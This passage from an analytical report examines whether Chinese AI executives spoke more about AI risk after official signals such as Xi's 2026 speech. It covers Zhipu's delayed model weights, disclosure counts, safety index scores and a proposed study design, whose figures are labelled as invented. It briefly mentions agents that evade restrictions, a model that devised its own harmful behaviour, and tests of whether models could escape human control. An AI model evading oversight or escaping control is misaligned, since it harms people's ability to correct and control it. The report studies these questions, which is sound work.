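| Zhipu | By November | Aimed to make its next model "fully self-training" | None |
| Tencent's chief AI scientist | By November | Called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" | None |

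Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, spoke at a press conference in Shanghai in the week of the foreign ministry's rebuff. In *‘Speed up their pace’*, Stan (2026) quotes him as saying that American developers, with their huge computing power, may perceive a type of risk that Chinese developers cannot. Xu said Chinese companies may need to go faster until they can feel it too, and added that development and risk management had to be balanced.

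Xu allowed that the Americans might be seeing something real, whereas the ministry had called their warnings fear-mongering. This is hard to explain as compliance, because he did not repeat the ministry's charge or, in the reported remarks, Xi's phrase about loss of control. But his call for balance resembles the old formula of giving equal weight to development and security, which Xi had repeated in July.

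Xu's premise has independent support from Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who also thinks that people at American labs may see more dangerous things because their work is further ahead. Xu's conclusion is weaker. A developer can learn about a danger from someone else's accident, and OpenAI had just had one. A company that takes precautions only after it reaches the danger will also take them too late. Huawei makes AI chips, so it stands to gain if Chinese developers hurry.

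A month earlier, on 14 August, Zhipu had already warned that its GLM-5.3 model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepSeek's paper on agents that evade restrictions came out within days of Xu's remarks.

Zhipu's Tang Jie had also raised the lag earlier than Xu. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that he told a Beijing summit in January that the gap between Chinese and American models may not have narrowed. If Xu is right about the gap, Lu's explanation for the leadership's new tone is less convincing, since she thinks Chinese models are approaching the frontier. Both can be right if Chinese models are close behind in some dangerous skills, such as hacking,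 and further behind in others.

### Self-improvement as a goal

The remarks from Zhipu and Tencent give the least support to the idea that official signals gave executives permission to talk about risk. *Qiushi* described AI that trains itself as a possible threat to human survival, yet Zhipu wants its next model to train itself fully, and Tencent's chief AI scientist treats the idea as ordinary. The leaders were evidently comfortable raising the subject, but the known remarks present it as an engineering task.

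Fang's second limit and the red line on self-improvement that Zhipu's chief executive signed in 2024 would both allow this if people still approved each new version. But the word "fully" leaves it unclear how much those people would still decide.

Official encouragement may have influenced these remarks more than Xi's warning did. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* notes that the new Five-Year Plan treats AGI as a separate track from general-purpose large models, so it is hard to keep reading the Chinese term as just versatile software. It also finds that a growing number of Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, though they don't generally imagine the rapid, software-only loop that is a common idea in Silicon Valley. People who expect slow improvement have less reason to fear an intelligence explosion. The blogger jacquesthibs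 similarly suspects that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in AI far more capable than people.

### An investor who had already spoken

Zhang Hongjiang went much further than the developers. In an interview published on 29 September, he told the Shanghai outlet Yicai that spending on keeping AI under control was far from adequate. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quotes him as saying, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival." The Chinese outlet published this even though it was close to what the Americans had been saying two weeks before.

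He also explained why AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Satellites and seismic sensors can detect nuclear facilities and tests, but AI is software and leaves few physical traces. Companies around the world also build AI, while a limited number of state institutions conduct nuclear tests. He therefore did not trust countries or companies to restrain themselves and wanted cross-border supervision.

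Zhang's remarks are weak evidence, however, that official signals gave executives permission to talk about risk. He had already used the nuclear comparison and spoken of human extinction in March 2024, before the plenum and more than two years before Xi's speech. He also now works for a venture capital firm, Source Code Capital, and gave the interview at a forum in Singapore. His new example was OpenAI's July accident, and he was most troubled that a model with no malicious purpose had devised its own harmful behaviour.

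### What the precautions were for

Zhipu's delay is the best corporate evidence in favour of the speech. Four weeks after Xi spoke, the company warned publicly that its own product could help people do harm, and it made a small sacrifice. This admission is more specific than anything in the companies' joint pledge. Delaying the weights matters because the company cannot recall them once people have downloaded them.

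The content of Zhipu's warning points to another cause, though. It was about hacking, not a model escaping control, and the model's measured ability gave the company a direct reason to issue it. The announcement was also good publicity, since calling a model dangerously capable advertises its ability. Concordia AI's August risk-monitoring update found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold, which suggests that such warnings were becoming hard to avoid.

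ByteDance's new department looks less like a response to Xi given the work it reportedly does. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, next to the unit that builds its models. But it reportedly grew out of a data team from 2023, and its described work is finding, cleaning, generating and grading training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. "Safety" may therefore refer to content and data. In October, Concordia AI wrote about a new ByteDance safety department, which may be this one or a later one with a different job.

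Moonshot's limits on cyber-offence resemble Zhipu's precaution. Concordia AI covered them on 29 October, in the same issue as China's new export controls on AI, so Moonshot may also have wanted to satisfy regulators. Both companies acted against misuse, not loss of control. Concordia AI had reported a similar imbalance in May, before the speech, when it found that protection against misuse was improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

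### Whether the quarrel cancelled the signal

The speech and OpenAI's accident seem to have expanded the range of what official publications would print more than what chief executives would say. *Qiushi* ran an essay about human judgement in July and addressed human survival in November. No serving head of a large Chinese developer is on record using Xi's words to warn that the company's own models might escape control.

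The dispute with the United States explains part of this, since it gave executives a reason to avoid agreeing with Amodei. But it cannot explain all of it, because the ministry's rebuff came eight weeks after the speech, and the main corporate warning in between was about hacking. Even after the rebuff, Zhang Hongjiang, a prominent person in the industry, echoed the American worry in an interview, and a Chinese publisher still ran it.

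The dispute more clearly affected the choice of examples and remedies. *Qiushi*'s website, Zhang and Fang all illustrated the danger with OpenAI's agents. The remedies in the official texts were better supervision and international governance, and did not include a pause by Chinese developers. Executives could therefore support self-improving AI, faster development and safety controls without contradicting officials in Beijing.

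Relations improved in November. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Donald Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though the short Chinese record of the meeting adds little detail. If fear of siding with the Americans held founders back, they should find it easier to speak while that agreement lasts.

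## Measuring whether executives' risk language followed official signals

Determining whether executives spoke about risk more often after official signals than they otherwise would have requires counting their statements about risk. Individual examples are not enough, because Chinese officials issued so many signals between 2023 and 2026 that it is easy to find a company statement soon after any of them.

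The table lists the main cases by date. Choosing the "next" statement takes some judgement. After the Third Plenum, for example, the table does not count Zhou Hongyi's August 2024 remark on hallucinations, because he was describing a technical flaw. Counting it would cut the delay from five months to about one. For Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, the table covers only DeepSeek.

| Signal | Authority | Next company statement or act | Delay | Risk named | Rival cause |
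|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 13 July 2023 | Binding regulation | Alibaba and Tencent reports on safety, December 2023 and January 2024 | 5 to 6 months | Mostly remedies; Tencent comes close to loss of control | Bletchley summit, OpenAI's research |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 20 October 2023 | Top leadership, aimed abroad | The same two reports | 2 to 3 months | As above | As above |
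| TC260's filing requirements, 29 February 2024 | Technical document that companies follow in order to file | Zhang Peng (Zhipu) and Li Hang (ByteDance) sign the red lines, March 2024 | Under 2 weeks | Misuse, loss of control | Scientists' meeting |
| Chinese-American talks on AI, 14 May 2024 | Diplomacy | Zhipu signs the Seoul commitments, 21 May; Wang Xiaochuan (Baichuan) speaks of extinction, June | 1 week; about a month | Severe risks; extinction | Seoul summit |
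| Third Plenum decision, 18 July 2024 | Highest-ranking text of the period | 17 companies endorse the domestic pledge, 24 December 2024 | 5 months | Mainly compliance wording | The Seoul text |
| TC260's first framework, 9 September 2024 | Voluntary | The same pledge | 3.5 months | As above | As above |
| Ding Xuexiang's Davos speech, 21 January 2025 | Standing Committee member, speaking abroad | MiniMax and 01.AI join the Seoul commitments, 7 February 2025 | 17 days | Severe risks, in a text others wrote | Paris summit |
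| Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, 17 February 2025 | Xi in person, but not about AI | Chen Deli (DeepSeek) predicts mass job losses, 7 November 2025 | Almost 9 months | Social harm | American forecasts |
| Politburo study session, 25 April 2025 | Xi, through a readout | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) signs the Shanghai Consensus, July 2025 | 3 months | Loss of control | Scientists' meeting |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 26 July 2025 | Conference document | Revised domestic pledge, the same day | None | Misuse | Shared diplomatic line |
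| TC260's second framework, September 2025 | Voluntary | Chen Deli's prediction | About 2 months | Social harm | American forecasts |
| Xi's speech in Shanghai, 17 July 2026 | Xi, full public text | Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | 4 weeks | Misuse (hacking) | The model's measured ability |
| TC260's third framework, 14 September 2026 | Voluntary | DeepSeek's paper on agents that evade restrictions, 19 September 2026 | 5 days | Close to loss of control | DeepSeek's own experience with agents |

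The shortest delays are the least convincing, because a long paper or an international meeting takes more than a week or two to prepare.

Chance alone would put many statements within a few weeks of a signal. The 13 signals span 38 months, or about one every 14 weeks. If they had come at even intervals, a statement made on a random day would have followed the latest signal by seven weeks on average. Zhipu's four-week delay in the summer of 2026 would therefore be unremarkable even if the company had ignored Xi's speech.

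The setting of a statement seems to matter more than its date. The plainest warnings in the table are Zhang and Li's red lines, Wang's remark about extinction and the declaration Zhu signed, and all three came at meetings organised by scientists or a research academy. The table is also biased because it starts with official signals and lists only what executives said afterwards, which leaves out statements made before the first signal and executives who never spoke.

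### What the existing counts measure

No known study has coded Chinese executives' statements about AI risk over time. Existing counts cover related things, mostly what companies publish about their models.

Concordia AI's 2025 report on AI safety in China found that few of 13 Chinese frontier developers disclosed safety assessments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, later counted individual models instead. It reviewed 857 that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 models, or 3.6%, had a published safety result specific to that model, and only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813. For the remaining 13 models, the developer presumably published something about safety, but no result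 that SemiAnalysis could match to the model.

The two methods can give very different results for the same company. A developer that releases 100 models and publishes one assessment counts as disclosing under the first method but scores very low under the second. The 3.6% figure covers more than five years, so by itself it can't show whether disclosure rose after any signal.

Publishing safety information is different from speaking publicly about risk. Specialists write a safety report about one model, often for other specialists. A chief executive may warn of extinction when the company has published no test results, or say nothing about risk when it has. Even where executives speak freely, their statements are a poor guide to what their companies do. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match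 their companies' commercial conduct.

ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reports that CAICT tested nine multimodal models and seven language models in the last quarter of 2024 but did not publicly attribute scores to companies. A count of disclosures would miss all 16 models. Pledges, by contrast, add to a count without anyone having to speak. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions another set of industry alliance commitments, on the safety of AI agents, with 13 Chinese signatories.

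Disclosure increased in the autumn of 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card describing the abilities and risks of its Hy4 model. The card was the first from a major Chinese AI company to include independent tests of frontier risks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control.

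These acts came about four months after Xi spoke of loss of control, and they address that harm more directly than Zhipu's delay did. But Chinese officials had announced plans for legislation covering the full life cycle of AI, which gave companies a reason to prepare. SemiAnalysis's figure had also been in the news since October, and a company might publish a system card only to avoid looking bad in the next count.

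Concordia AI, one of the main organisations that monitor Chinese developers, assessed DeepSeek. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that Concordia designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed beforehand on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These terms protect the results fairly well. But Concordia has now worked for a company whose disclosures it may count, so a second team should check any future count.

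Safety research has grown more steadily. Concordia AI's spring 2024 report, *The State of AI Safety in China*, found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety a month and 11 key research groups. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), the report's 2026 edition counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. It identified 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored roughly one paper in ten. These figures mainly describe academics, not company leaders. Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on 14 July, three days before Xi's speech, so its figures cannot reflect any response to the speech.

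Concordia also runs a monitoring platform that tests models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. These tests measure how models behave, which can get worse even while executives talk more about safety.

### The Future of Life Institute's scores

The institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to a repeated measurement of Chinese companies. Reviewers grade each company from F to A+, and the institute averages the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The last row gives the mean for the five foreign companies included in all three editions: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

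| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| Five foreign companies, mean | 1.76 | 1.87 | 1.78 |

Between the first two editions, Zhipu and DeepSeek gained almost 0.6 points on average, while the foreign companies gained 0.1. TC260 released its second framework in that interval, which might explain the rise. The two companies then lost about 0.4 points over the following half-year, although officials had not withdrawn anything they had said about risk.

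Changes in the index may explain part of the rise. Between the two editions, the panel grew from six reviewers to eight, and the information-sharing section grew from six indicators to ten. One new indicator covered the Seoul commitments, so Zhipu could gain credit in December 2025 for having signed them in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers also praised practices that Chinese regulations require, such as content labelling and incident reporting.

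Only one of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition directly concerns what leaders say about extreme risks. The institute's written comments are more useful for tracking this. In December 2025 it noted that Zhipu's leaders had spoken more explicitly about existential risk and that DeepSeek's employees had become more outspoken about frontier risks. It had stopped collecting evidence on 8 November, the day after Chen Deli's warning in Wuzhen. DeepSeek's grade was an F again by the next edition, though there is no sign that its staff had retracted their statements.

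The scores also depend on foreign expectations. In the first edition to include two Chinese companies, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it was judging them by norms of self-governance and information-sharing that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

### A study of speech

In a sound study, researchers would count talk about risk directly and make most of their choices before seeing the results.

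1. **Fix the list of speakers.** Choose people by position, for example everyone who was chief executive, founder or chief scientist of a Chinese model developer in mid-2023. A list based on today's leading companies would be misleading. SemiAnalysis's nine do not include Baichuan or 01.AI, whose leaders both spoke about safety before the plenum. Leaving them out would understate early talk of risk and exaggerate any later rise.
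2. **Fix the list of signals.** It should include signals that point the other way, such as CAICT's low ranking of loss of control in November 2025. Local texts matter too, since Ng counted six provincial-level jurisdictions with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence in 2024.
3. **Collect all their public remarks.** Talks that never mention risk are as important as those that do, because the study needs to know what share of all talks mention it.
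4. **Hide the dates from the coders.** Two people should classify each talk separately, working from transcripts without dates or model names. They should record the harm named, whether the speaker used an official phrase, whether the audience was Chinese, and whether someone had asked about risk.
5. **Compare equal periods before and after each signal.** The same comparison around dates with no signal would show how much the figures move anyway.
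6. **Use foreign executives as a control.** If they began to talk about risk at the same time and to the same extent, the Chinese signal probably wasn't the cause.

The fourth step needs clear rules for borderline remarks. Thorbecke reports that Zhipu's Tang Jie recently spoke of the need for international cooperation on AI that improves itself, "so that we can guarantee the safety" of the whole world. He was talking about loss of control, but in the quoted words he doesn't say what would go wrong. One coder could assign this remark to the fourth level of speech and another to no level. If the two often disagreed, an apparent trend might come from the coding.

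The foreign control group is needed because companies outside China were changing too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of AI companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. An increase among Chinese companies that year would support the permission explanation only if it were larger than the increase among foreign companies.

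### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that coders compare the six months before a signal with the six months after it.

| Group | Talks that mention risk, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese executives | 6 of 60 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | +5 points |
| Foreign executives | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 100 (28%) | +8 points |

A newspaper could report that Chinese executives' warnings had doubled, from 6 to 12. But they also gave more talks, and the share of talks that mention risk rose by only 5 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

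√(0.10 × 0.90 / 60 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 80) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 points.

The rise is smaller than its standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 16, so chance could easily explain the change.

The Chinese increase is also 3 points smaller than the foreign one, which does not support the permission explanation. This comparison is even less certain, with a standard error of about 8 points. The order also reverses in proportional terms, because the Chinese share rose by 50% and the foreign share by 40%. Researchers therefore need to choose between points and proportions before they see the data, or they could pick whichever suits them.

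A study of this size would detect only large effects. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 15% in the share of talks that mention risk would require about 680 Chinese talks in each period. With 60 and 80 talks, the share would have to rise from 10% to roughly 27% for the same chance of detection. Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every talk as independent. If Zhou Hongyi gave all six of the additional talks that mention risk, the increase would reflect a change in only one executive.

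### What could distort the result

Deleted posts are the hardest problem to fix. If censors or companies remove the most alarming remarks, an archive makes executives look calmer than they were. An official signal could also make censors more tolerant, so more posts about risk would survive and the measured share of talk about risk would rise even if executives had said nothing new. That rise would reflect the signal's effect on censors rather than on executives. The best protection is to save posts as they appear and check later which ones were deleted, but this is no longer possible for most of 2023 to 2025.

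Translated sources introduce a different bias, since foreign reporters are more likely to translate a frightening remark than a dull one. Translation can also change a remark's meaning, as it did in one English report of Chen Deli's forecast of job losses. Coders should therefore work from Chinese recordings or transcripts.

Signals also come close together. Concordia AI's newsletter for January to March 2025 covers Ding's Davos speech, the Paris summit and the launch of CnAISDA. Over two weeks in September 2026, Concordia AI covered a regulator's warning about loss of control, TC260's third framework and the foreign debate about slowing AI development. The April 2025 study session is the best candidate for a clean comparison because it came eight weeks after the Politburo's session on public security and three months before that year's World AI Conference.

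Even then, a slower cause, such as the swings in national confidence that Singer and Sheehan describe, could affect both officials and executives. After the success of DeepSeek's R1, for example, China both pushed AI harder as a source of growth and began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

R1 also made Chinese developers famous, so journalists wanted to interview them. Using shares instead of totals corrects for the number of interviews, but not for the questions asked. Zhang Peng gave his views on superintelligence in September 2025 because a reporter asked. If foreign journalists ask about danger more often than Chinese ones, a company's leaders will seem more worried as its fame abroad grows. Coding prompted and unprompted remarks separately would help, although Chen Deli's warning about jobs, which answered a question about open-source models,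 is hard to place in either group.

Leaders of companies that help write the signals may change their language about risk months before the official date, which makes before-and-after comparisons less reliable. The study could analyse these companies separately, but few companies would remain in the group that had no part in the writing. Even DeepSeek had contributed to standards on frontier risks by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.
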